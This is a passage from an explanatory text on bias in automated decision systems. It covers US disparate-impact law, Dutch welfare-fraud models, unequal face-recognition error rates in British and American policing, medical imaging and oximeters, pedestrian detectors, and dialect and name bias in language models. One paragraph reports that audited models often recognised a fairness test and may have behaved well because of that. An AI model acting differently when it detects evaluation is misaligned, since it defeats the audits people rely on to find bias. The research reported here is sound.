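In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which sets a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, soon dropped its existing ones. On 4 June 2026 its chair signed a plan that rules out ever suing on this basis, according to The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC's Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional*.

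Five days later the Justice Department supplied a constitutional argument. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), its Office of Legal Counsel claims that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who fear liability for unequal results will consider race and adjust their decisions to equalize those results. The office argues that this is racial discrimination, which the Constitution forbids the government to practise or to compel indirectly. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, whose fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it than others.

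The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that disparate impact is lawful only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. In its view, tests and background checks are presumptively job-related, and an employer need only show that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose. The worker must prove that the practice caused the disparity and that an alternative would work equally well at no greater cost. The opinion also rejects the existing federal guidelines, which call for detailed studies showing that a test with adverse impact predicts job performance. It does not address age claims.

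Former leaders of the EEOC replied on 1 July in a statement summarised in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They argue that the Civil Rights Act has always covered more than intentional discrimination, since its original text also bans practices that "tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They say the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence that no other justice joined, and offers no evidence that employers respond with race-based decisions. They also call disparate impact one of the few legal reasons employers have to check whether automated tools create unjustified barriers.

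New Haven shows that the government's worry has some basis, but the Supreme Court ruled against the city, so the law already had a remedy for employers who overreact. An employer can also reduce a disparity without treating anyone differently by race, for example by training a model to predict job performance instead of resemblance to its current staff and applying it to every applicant. The burden of proof is a more practical difficulty. Bommasani and colleagues had four million applications and the vendor's cooperation, and still could not determine whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers as well. A rejected applicant who had to prove this at the outset would be very unlikely to succeed.

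The opinion binds the EEOC but not the courts, so private lawsuits such as Mobley's can continue. States have also passed their own laws. Illinois has banned using AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect, and since October 2026 employers in Connecticut cannot defend themselves by saying that an AI tool made the decision, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. A state audit in December 2025 found that New York City was enforcing its bias-audit law ineffectively, misrouting complaints and reviewing employers' published audits only superficially.

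### Two Dutch benefit systems

Governments also use models to decide whom to investigate, as the American tax authorities did with audits. From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a model that scored applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which made this a simpler failing than the one at pymetrics. The country's data protection authority concluded in July 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

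Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official who reviewed the highest-scoring applications received no information about why the model had picked them. The tax administration could then demand that parents repay an entire benefit because of a small mistake, such as a missing signature. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families, many of whom had debts they could not pay, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021.

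The model caused only some of this harm. Officials also pursued groups of parents through fraud investigations into childcare agencies, and the repayment rule could ruin a family no matter how the tax administration had identified it. The official findings establish that the model used nationality, but not how many families would have avoided harm if it hadn't.

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications for investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the project. The city left out nationality, sex and obvious proxies such as postcodes, and tested the model for bias before using it. The first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers then reweighted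 the training data, giving some records more influence than others, and the gap shrank.

In 2023 Amsterdam ran a pilot on real applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often. The model also did not clearly improve on the caseworkers' own choices, and the city abandoned it that November. The correction may have failed because the new applicants differed from the people in the old investigation files to which it had been fitted. Amsterdam could detect the new bias within months because it knew the applicants' nationality and sex, whereas nobody had recorded the race of most applicants that pymetrics screened.

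## Unequal accuracy in policing, medicine and vehicles

Recognising faces, reading scans and detecting pedestrians are tasks with correct answers. Whether a photograph shows the man the police want is a matter of fact, while people may disagree about which applicant deserved a job. This makes a model's errors easier to count. The errors can also do more harm than a lost interview, since a false match can put an innocent person in a cell and a missed tumour can kill.

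### Face recognition since Gender Shades

Public concern about unequal accuracy dates largely from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by sex and skin tone. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The companies responded quickly, and Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported in 2019 that Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped from about 21% to under 2%. Since Microsoft mostly fixed the fault within months, it was probably not hard to fix, and it seems likely that nobody had looked for it.

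*Gender Shades* tested programs that classify faces by gender, although people often cite it as a study of face recognition. Recognition is a different task, in which a program converts each face into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. A passport gate makes one comparison, between the traveller and the photo in the passport. A police search compares one face with everyone in a database. In both cases, a threshold determines how similar two faces must be to count as a match, and a false match means the program has confused two people.

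The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of such programs. For its 2019 study, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs from government files. In one-to-one comparisons, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Gaps in missed matches were much smaller. Some algorithms from Chinese developors had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data is one cause. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that different programs now lead the rankings but the gaps between groups remain.

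### The British police database

In Britain, a public laboratory has tested the face-recognition program that every police force uses, whereas a NIST ranking covers many programs that no force has bought. British police take a picture from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera and search for the face among about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 25,000 searches a month. The program returns a list of candidates for a trained operator to look through, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator accepts.

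The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this program, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, to search a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between women and men and between Asian, Black and white people. In 3,513 searches the database also held a picture of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so anyone the program returned was the wrong person. The false positive identification rate is the share of this second set of searches that returned somebody above the threshold.

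| Threshold | Right person found, when in the database | Wrong person returned, when not: everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

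At a threshold of 0.80, about one search in ten for a Black woman who was not in the database returned somebody else. The rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so an average for all Black people hides the large difference between women and men. Asian men had a higher rate than Black men, at 5.3%. People under 42 also had more false matches than older people.

The 0.04% rate for white people probably rests on a single false match, since its standard error is as large as the rate itself. Claims that the program is "100 times" worse for some groups come from dividing by this rate or a similarly small one, so the true ratio could be quite different. The gap itself is not in doubt, because the laboratory calculated that chance would produce one this large less than once in a thousand tests.

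Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false matches but created a racial gap in how often the program found people who were in the database. It found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers, 91.3% of the white volunteers and 86.9% of the Black volunteers. At 0.85, the laboratory detected no significant gap in false matches and the program still found 97.4% of the volunteers in the database, so 0.85 looks like a good compromise on these photographs.

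A false match can make a suspect of somebody in the database who looks like the person in the search picture, usually a member of the same demographic group. It does not directly harm the person in the picture. To estimate who would be wrongly matched, the laboratory reweighted its results as if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests in England and Wales. Black women make up 1% of those arrests, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would be 9% of the top candidates wrongly returned. For Asian men the figures are 7% and 27%, and for white men 69% and 29%.

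Real searches differ from the test in ways that could make errors more or less likely. The real database is about a hundred times larger, so it holds more people who resemble any given face. It also holds far fewer Black women than white men, so fewer of them can be mistaken for one another. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well lit, while CCTV pictures often aren't. The percentages describe the program's performance under fixed conditions, and nobody has published the rate of wrong leads in actual police work.

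### A higher threshold, then the old one

In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the policing minister, Jones (2026), said the Home Office had the laboratory's first findings in March 2024. Drawing on internal documents, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and that the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

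At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have left about 10,000 more searches with no candidate. The published figures don't include how many of those candidates would have been the right person, although the decision depended on it. In the laboratory's test, going from 0.70 to 0.85 would have removed nearly all the false matches and lowered the correct match rate by only 2.4 percentage points, so most of the lost leads would have been worthless. A blurred CCTV picture scores lower even when the match is correct, so the police must have lost more good leads than the test implies. The Home Office and the NPCC have refused to say which threshold is in use, but the Home Office says the police's setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the test, that happened only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below.

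The NPCC's lead for the database said in a statement carried by DESIblitz that the council had not taken the decision lightly and had restored the old threshold to protect the public. The council's main defence is that people check every match. This is a serious argument, because rejecting a false match spares that person harm, whereas missing a true one may let a rapist go free. But it needs evidence that the checks work, and work equally well for everyone. Psychologists have long found that people are worse at recognising faces from ethnic groups other than their own. Operators also see only the closest lookalikes from 19 million photographs, which are the hardest to tell apart. The checks may therefore be least reliable for the people the program most often confuses.

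Oversight was poor too. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, heard about the bias only days before the laboratory's results came out in December 2025. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing. Two elected police commissioners, speaking for their national association, the APCC, concluded that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

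The Home Office has bought a replacement program from another company, Idemia. In its summary of the laboratory's test, the Home Office says that at some settings the program is highly accurate and shows no significant difference between groups. The program was not in general use in March 2026. On 19 March the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the home secretary, in its letter *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), whether police were still using the old program and whether anything would restrict them to the fairer settings of the new one. Six days later Jones told Parliament that police would test the new service "in the coming months", before any decision on a rollout. She added that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on the NPCC's behalf and that the Home Office issues no guidance on it. Buying the new program therefore doesn't by itself guarantee equal error rates.

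A newer version of the program might also have helped. Cognitec told Biometric Update that several upgrades since version 5.5 had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). On 4 November 2026 the government announced a new law on police face recognition and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

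### Live cameras

Live systems scan people in the street and compare them with a watchlist, which is far smaller than the national database. False alerts are rare. According to Parliament's research office, POST, London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct and led to 962 arrests. The ten false alerts came from more than three million scans, or about one in 300,000. The rate is low partly because very few passers-by resemble anyone on the list. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know how often alerts are wrong, which was about one time in 200.

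Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported that a rail police trial in London scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. The false match shows that the system can make mistakes, but it cannot show bias, whoever the person was, because even an unbiased system's first error would affect someone. Showing bias requires comparing error rates between groups, using the number of errors and the number of people scanned in each group.

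Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false facial recognition alerts were for Black people, according to Biometric Update's *Live facial recognition vans spread across seven additional UK cities*, but nobody knows how many of the three million faces scanned belonged to Black people. If 30% did, about twice the Black share of London's population, the probability of eight or more of the ten false alerts being for Black people by chance would be about one in 600. If half did, because of where the police parked their vans, that chance would be about one in 18. So there is probably a real disparity. Its source is less clear, because a watchlist with many Black people on it gives Black passers-by more faces to be confused with, even if the program treats all faces alike.

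The Home Office minister Hanson (2026), in *Biometrics*, told Parliament that the laboratory's test of live recognition had found no significant differences by sex, age or ethnicity at the settings police use. The false alert rate was one in 6,000 with 10,000 people on the watchlist. The low overall rate is reassuring, but the test offers much less reassurance that accuracy is equal across groups. With so few errors to compare, a test of a few hundred volunteers could easily miss a large relative difference.

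Essex Police commissioned a field test of its facial recognition cameras, which Wilding and Booth describe in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford while the cameras were in use. The system correctly identified about half of the people on the watchlist. It was significantly more likely to identify Black people than others, and more likely to identify men than women. Six people were misidentified, four of them Black, though only a quarter of the actors were Black. If errors were independent and equally likely for every actor, four or more of the six would involve Black people about 4% of the time. This suggests bias, but a single different error would have changed the conclusion.

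The larger finding in Essex was that the cameras were more likely to correctly identify wanted people if they were Black. This finding is harder to judge. If two equally guilty people walk past and the Black one is more likely to be caught, the law falls more heavily on one group, but a wanted man has no right to escape because the camera is bad at recognising people like him. The National Physical Laboratory tested the same technology and found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. Essex Police paused the cameras, worked with the supplier and revised its procedures. In March 2026 it said it was confident it could start using them again.

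### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face recognition search using a blurry security video had returned his old driving licence photograph. The search report was marked as only a lead and not grounds for arrest. A detective had then put the photograph in a line-up for a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the video, and she had picked Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody. In 2024 Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based on a face recognition result alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

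Other American cases are similar. Nijeer Parks spent ten days in a New Jersey jail in 2019. Randal Reid spent almost a week in jail in Georgia in 2022 over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023 when she was eight months pregnant, although nobody had described the suspect as pregnant. By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted eight such arrests, most of them of Black people, and found that basic police work such as checking alibis would probably have cleared most of the suspects before they were arrested. That April, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described.

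In each case the program supplied a wrong name and people then failed to check it. The line-ups are especially suspect because the program picks out whoever in the database looks most like the culprit. A witness who then picks the same person adds very little evidence, though to a judge it looks like independent confirmation. Either better software or a phone call to check where the suspect had been would have prevented some of these arrests.

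Most of the known victims were Black, but that count alone can't establish whether they were victims of bias or only of error. Black Americans are overrepresented in mugshot collections and may be the subject of more searches, and the known cases are mostly those that reached a lawyer or a journalist. American police forces don't publish searches and errors by race, so nobody can calculate error rates by race.

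The British test allows a rough estimate of how many false matches result from the gap between the false-match rates for Black and white people. Suppose police search for 1,000 Black people who are not in the database, using a threshold of 0.80. On the laboratory's figures, 55 searches would return a false match, compared with fewer than one at the rate for white people, so almost all the false matches would result from the gap. At a threshold of 0.70, the numbers are 510 and 116, and the gap would account for about 77%. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many cancers are due to smoking. The estimate gives a probability for a typical case but cannot prove anything about a particular one. It also doesn't apply to American searches that used other programs and databases.

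Wilding and Boffey found that, by November 2025, British police had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. Two months later, police arrested an Asian man for a burglary 100 miles away in a city he had never visited, after retrospective face recognition software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. Live face recognition cameras also misidentified Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, who says that police in London held him for 30 minutes until he could prove who he was. Police inspectors are now looking for other wrongful arrests. The earlier absence of reports was weak evidence, because a force that doesn't record why it suspected the wrong person will have nothing to report.

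The ICO's audits of five police forces show how much depends on the staff. Winson, in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*, reports that the regulator made 107 recommendations in August 2026, including some on training, senior oversight and checks for accuracy and bias. Some critics object to the surveillance itself and would not accept the technology even if every group had the same error rate. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that face recognition is too dangerous in police hands whether or not it is fully accurate.

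### Medical imaging

Unlike the care-management algorithm, which accurately predicted the wrong outcome, imaging models usually predict the right one, such as whether a lung is diseased, but they may be less accurate for some patients.

In a 2021 *Nature Medicine* study, Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on three public collections of chest X-rays, totalling more than 700,000 images. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with some abnormality whom the model labelled "no finding". If a clinic used these labels to prioritise patients, underdiagnosed people would wait longer or go home. Underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid. The opposite error, labelling a healthy patient as ill, tended to be less common in the same groups, which suggests that the models were more likely to label these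 patients healthy rather than simply making more errors of both kinds.

Mélanie Bernhardt, Charles Jones and Ben Glocker replied in 2022 that the data could not support a firm conclusion about the models. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and it might have made more mistakes for some groups. Disease was also less common in some groups, and a lower base rate can by itself mean more missed cases and fewer false alarms, as in the loan table. Both objections are good ones, but they concern the cause, which makes no difference to a patient whose disease the model misses.

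Newer models have not removed the problem. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* in 2025 that a leading chest X-ray model, trained on images together with radiologists' reports, underdiagnosed marginalised groups more than board-certified radiologists did, with some of the largest gaps for Black women. The comparison with doctors is useful because a model with a disparity may still be an improvement if the doctors it assists have a larger one, which was not the case here.

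These were research models, and there is less evidence about products that regulators have cleared. Derek Nguyen, Lars Grimm and colleagues (2024) ran cleared breast-screening software on scans from 4,855 women without cancer. Compared with white women, Black women had about 1.5 times the odds of a false alarm and Asian women about 0.7 times. Women in their seventies also had more false alarms than those in their fifties. A false alarm can lead to another scan, a biopsy and some frightening weeks. Because none of the women had cancer, the study couldn't show whether the software also missed tumours more often in some groups.

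Most manufacturers of medical AI devices publish too little for anyone to check whether their products work equally well for different groups of patients. A review in *JAMA Network Open* by Daniel Windecker and colleagues (2025) examined 903 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised. Only 56% had a reported clinical performance study. Of those studies, 29% gave results by sex and 23% addressed age groups. An earlier review of 692 devices found that manufacturers reported the race or ethnicity of test participants for fewer than 4%. A hospital buying one of these devices usually can't tell whether it works equally well for its own patients, and the lack of reported disparities is very weak evidence that few exist.

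### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It shines red and infrared light into the finger and compares how much of each passes through. Blood rich in oxygen absorbs less red light than blood without it, and the device uses measurements from volunteers to convert the ratio into a percentage. Melanin also absorbs light, so if most of the volunteers had light skin, the conversion will be slightly inaccurate for people with dark skin. This fault can be recognised as a representation problem, even though the device doesn't learn from data as a neural network does.

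In a 2020 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood tests. At the University of Michigan's hospital, when the oximeter showed a safe-looking 92 to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of readings for Black patients and 3.6% of those for white patients. During the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors used oximeter readings to decide who needed oxygen, drugs or a bed. Ashraf Fawzy and colleagues (2022) found that because of inflated readings, Black and Hispanic patients appeared to qualify for treatment later than they should have, and some never appeared to qualify.

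The FDA treated this as a problem with the device. It issued a safety communication in 2021, and in January 2025 it proposed that manufacturers test oximeters on at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones. Its previous guidance had asked for ten people, at least two of them with dark skin. The FDA asked whether the reading was accurate enough for everyone who would rely on it, so nobody had to prove that a manufacturer meant to discriminate or settle which definition of fairness was correct. That question is much easier than the ones raised by COMPAS, largely because a blood test can show the true oxygen level and making the device accurate for dark skin does not disadvantage anyone else.

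### Pedestrians

Driverless cars use detectors to find people in camera images, usually alongside radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In 2019, Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern tested several detectors on street scenes and found them about five percentage points less accurate for pedestrians with darker skin. Night-time images and partly hidden pedestrians did not fully explain the gap.

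Xinyue Li and colleagues later ran a larger test with eight detectors and more than 8,000 images. In the first version of their study, from 2023, the detectors found adults about 20 percentage points more often than children, and light-skinned people 7.5 points more often than dark-skinned people. The difference between men and women was about one point. Children take up less of the picture and appear less often in most training data. The age gap is larger and better supported than the skin-tone gap, though it has attracted less attention.

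A car's cameras take many images of a pedestrian, so the miss rate per image is not the risk on the road. Suppose a detector misses 20% of adults and 40% of children in any one image. If the misses were independent, it would miss an adult in five images running about 0.03% of the time and a child about 1% of the time, so the child's risk would be 32 times the adult's instead of twice. But the misses are not independent, because whatever hides a child in one image will probably hide her in the next, so the real risks would be higher and the ratio smaller. The studies also tested publicly available research models, while car companies keep their own detectors secret, and lidar doesn't depend on skin tone in the way a camera might.

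No known investigation has traced a road injury to a difference in how well a vehicle detects people from different groups, though perception errors have killed people. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Nothing in the findings suggests that the software would have done better with a pedestrian from another group.

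Researchers have measured accuracy gaps in medical imaging too, but no investigator is known to have traced a patient's injury to one. Oximeters have the best evidence of harm, because researchers could compare each reading with a blood test and then follow what happened to the patients. Few hospitals keep comparable records for imaging models, and an accident investigator examining a single crash has no comparison group.

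## Bias in language and image models

Anyone can test a language model for bias by sending it the same résumé twice and changing only the name. Researchers have done this many times, and the results have changed as newer models have come out. A model from 2023 preferred white applicants by about as much as human employers do. Many later models preferred Black applicants, and for some released in 2026, changing the name hardly affects the results in simple tests. Other signs of a person's identity, such as the dialect they write in, can still make a large difference.

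### How models pick up associations

A language model learns to predict the next token, so it absorbs the regularities in its training text. Suppose that in this text, the next word after "the nurse said that" is "she" nine times as often as "he". The prediction with the lowest log loss then gives "she" a probability of 0.9. If the model always writes the most likely word, every nurse in its stories will be a woman, which is another case of bias amplification. Models learn to link groups to character traits in the same way. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) mentions early word models that placed "woman" close to "homemaker" and "man" close to "computer programmer", and the finding that GPT-3 associated Muslims with violence more than it did Christians.

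Some kinds of writing hardly appear in training text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, partly because the filters that clean these datasets remove it disproportionately. Models can also learn from parodies of the dialect on the web.

Post-training adds the preferences of the people who rate answers. A typical reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, and estimates the chance that a rater prefers the first as 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))). If raters choose the answer in standard English 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good, its fitted score will be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Tuning then pushes the language model towards standard English. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research in which reward models often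 gave lower scores to text in African American English and were about 4% less accurate on it. Opinions can enter in the same way. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) reviews evidence that the views models express on American policy are closest to those of younger, college-educated liberals.

Tuning a model on ratings may remove insults but leave the associations behind them. Raters can easily spot an insult and mark it down, but they are much less likely to notice that the model recommends worse jobs to people who write in a certain way.

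### Dialect prejudice

Sociolinguists study prejudice with the matched-guise technique, in which people listen to speakers of two dialects and judge their character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted it for language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English, and put both versions, neither of which mentions race, into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be". They then compared each adjective's probability as the next word after the two versions. If "lazy" had a probability of 0.002 after the dialect version and 0.001 after the standard one, the log of the ratio would be ln 2, or 0.69. Averaging these log ratios over many texts gives the strength of the association between the adjective and the dialect.

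When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4's top adjectives included "intelligent" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The twelve models tested also matched these speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder and the models had to choose between death and life imprisonment, they chose death in 27.7% of cases with dialect statements and 22.8% of cases with standard English ones.

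Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback. The adjectives the models associated with African Americans became much more favourable, rising from −0.2 to 1.0 on a scale from −2 to 2, but those for speakers of African American English hardly changed, moving from −1.1 to −1.0. This supports the idea that tuning hides prejudice instead of removing it, although the two models may have differed in other ways. All twelve models in the study have since been superseded, and no court was using them to decide cases.

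Newer models have the same problem. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, short texts in both dialects and asked yes-or-no questions about them. On average, the models were 31 percentage points less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in dialect, and 77 points less likely to call it professional in tone, with the same direction in all 19. But when Törnberg signalled race with a name instead, every model rated Black applicants as slightly more hireable than white ones, by three points on average. An employer who tested only names would conclude that the models did not disadvantage Black applicants.

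Part of the dialect result may reflect how casual the texts are. Many human readers would also call a casual text unprofessional, and a model that predicts their reaction is in a sense accurate. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models responded negatively to any dialect, or to any departure from standard English, and found that neither explained the results. In any case, the way a defendant speaks is not evidence of guilt, so the verdicts are biased by any reasonable legal standard.

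It is less clear whether an explicit label helps. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs and asked three models to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gaps between ratings of the two versions grew when a model saw them together, as it might when ranking applicants, and grew again when the prompt named the dialect. They present this as contradicting the earlier finding that models judge African Americans more favorably when race is explicit. The two findings can be reconciled, because a question about African Americans in general gives the model no text to judge, while a dialect label draws attention to the features the model marks down. Fine-tuning one model to give both versions the same score reduced the gap on several traits, but less reliably when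 the tweets appeared side by side.

### Changing only the name

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) is the most recent large audit of name-based bias. It covers hiring, lending and emergency triage decisions by five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each kind of decision, the researchers put 40 names on 12 otherwise unchanged profiles and asked the models for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four people. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points. Being listed first affected a candidate's rank at least as much as race did.

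A model might behave well because it recognises the test. When the researchers showed one profile under several names and later asked what the request had been for, the models usually answered that it was a fairness or bias test. They rarely gave that answer when the names were spread across profiles of different quality, and the rankings still showed no detectable racial gap. This result is less certain for lending and triage, where the study could have missed a small penalty in the rankings. The study also used minimal prompts, and real employers may use more detailed ones.

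Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, show how the direction of bias changed between generations of models. For about 6,000 real job adverts, they gave 14 models pairs of applicants who differed only in name and asked whether to call each applicant. GPT-3.5 gave different answers for the two applicants in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.1% of the total, about the same as the gap among human employers in the study of 83,000 fake applications. The table gives the gap in percentage points for four of the models.

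| Model | Callback gap, white minus Black | Callback gap, men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | +2.1 | +1.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | not significant | −5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | not significant | not significant |

No tested model released after GPT-3.5 significantly favoured white or male applicants. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected and then became more precise. This explanation fits OpenAI's models, but only one model in the study dates from 2023, and the researchers did not compare any model before and after tuning.

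Gaps between groups can reappear when the prompt is more realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks added company names, descriptions of company culture, and instructions to accept only the top 10% of candidates to hiring prompts. Models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash then offered interviews to Black and female candidates more often, by up to 12 percentage points. Telling the models not to discriminate had worked in simpler tests but failed here. The researchers also found the patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to race and sex and neutralised them as it ran, which usually cut the gap to under one percentage point with little loss of performance.

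*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language in a job advert could lead models to favour non-white candidates, while mentions of "cultural fit" could count against them.

Older systems of a different type gave much worse results. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. They used more than 500 of each, across nine occupations, and changed the names on the résumés. The models favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of comparisons and female-associated names in only 11.1%, and they never preferred Black men to white men. These are percentages of statistical comparisons, so they don't mean that 85% of Black applicants would lose out. Embedding models don't write answers for people to rate, so they may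 never have had the tuning that makes chatbots careful about race.

A model can favour different groups depending on the question. It could, for example, shortlist women slightly more often than men and still suggest paying them less. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. All five gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 1% to 2.8%. Some of the gap came from the résumés' wording, which described male applicants in stereotypically male terms, such as "decisive" where the female version had "empathetic". When the descriptions were identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models asked to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of the four when they were asked to act as a senior expert.

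Unlike the pymetrics study, all these audits used laboratory prompts, and none tested a product that employers use to screen applicants. Some evidence comes from real use of chatbots, though not for hiring decisions. OpenAI studied how ChatGPT's answers changed with the user's name and reported in 2024 that fewer than 1% of the differences reflected a harmful stereotype.

### Patients and care records

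Omar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that varied the patient's stated identity or circumstances but not the medical facts. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They also recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. Extra care can cause harm, since an invasive procedure carries risks and a psychiatric referral can delay treatment of a physical illness.

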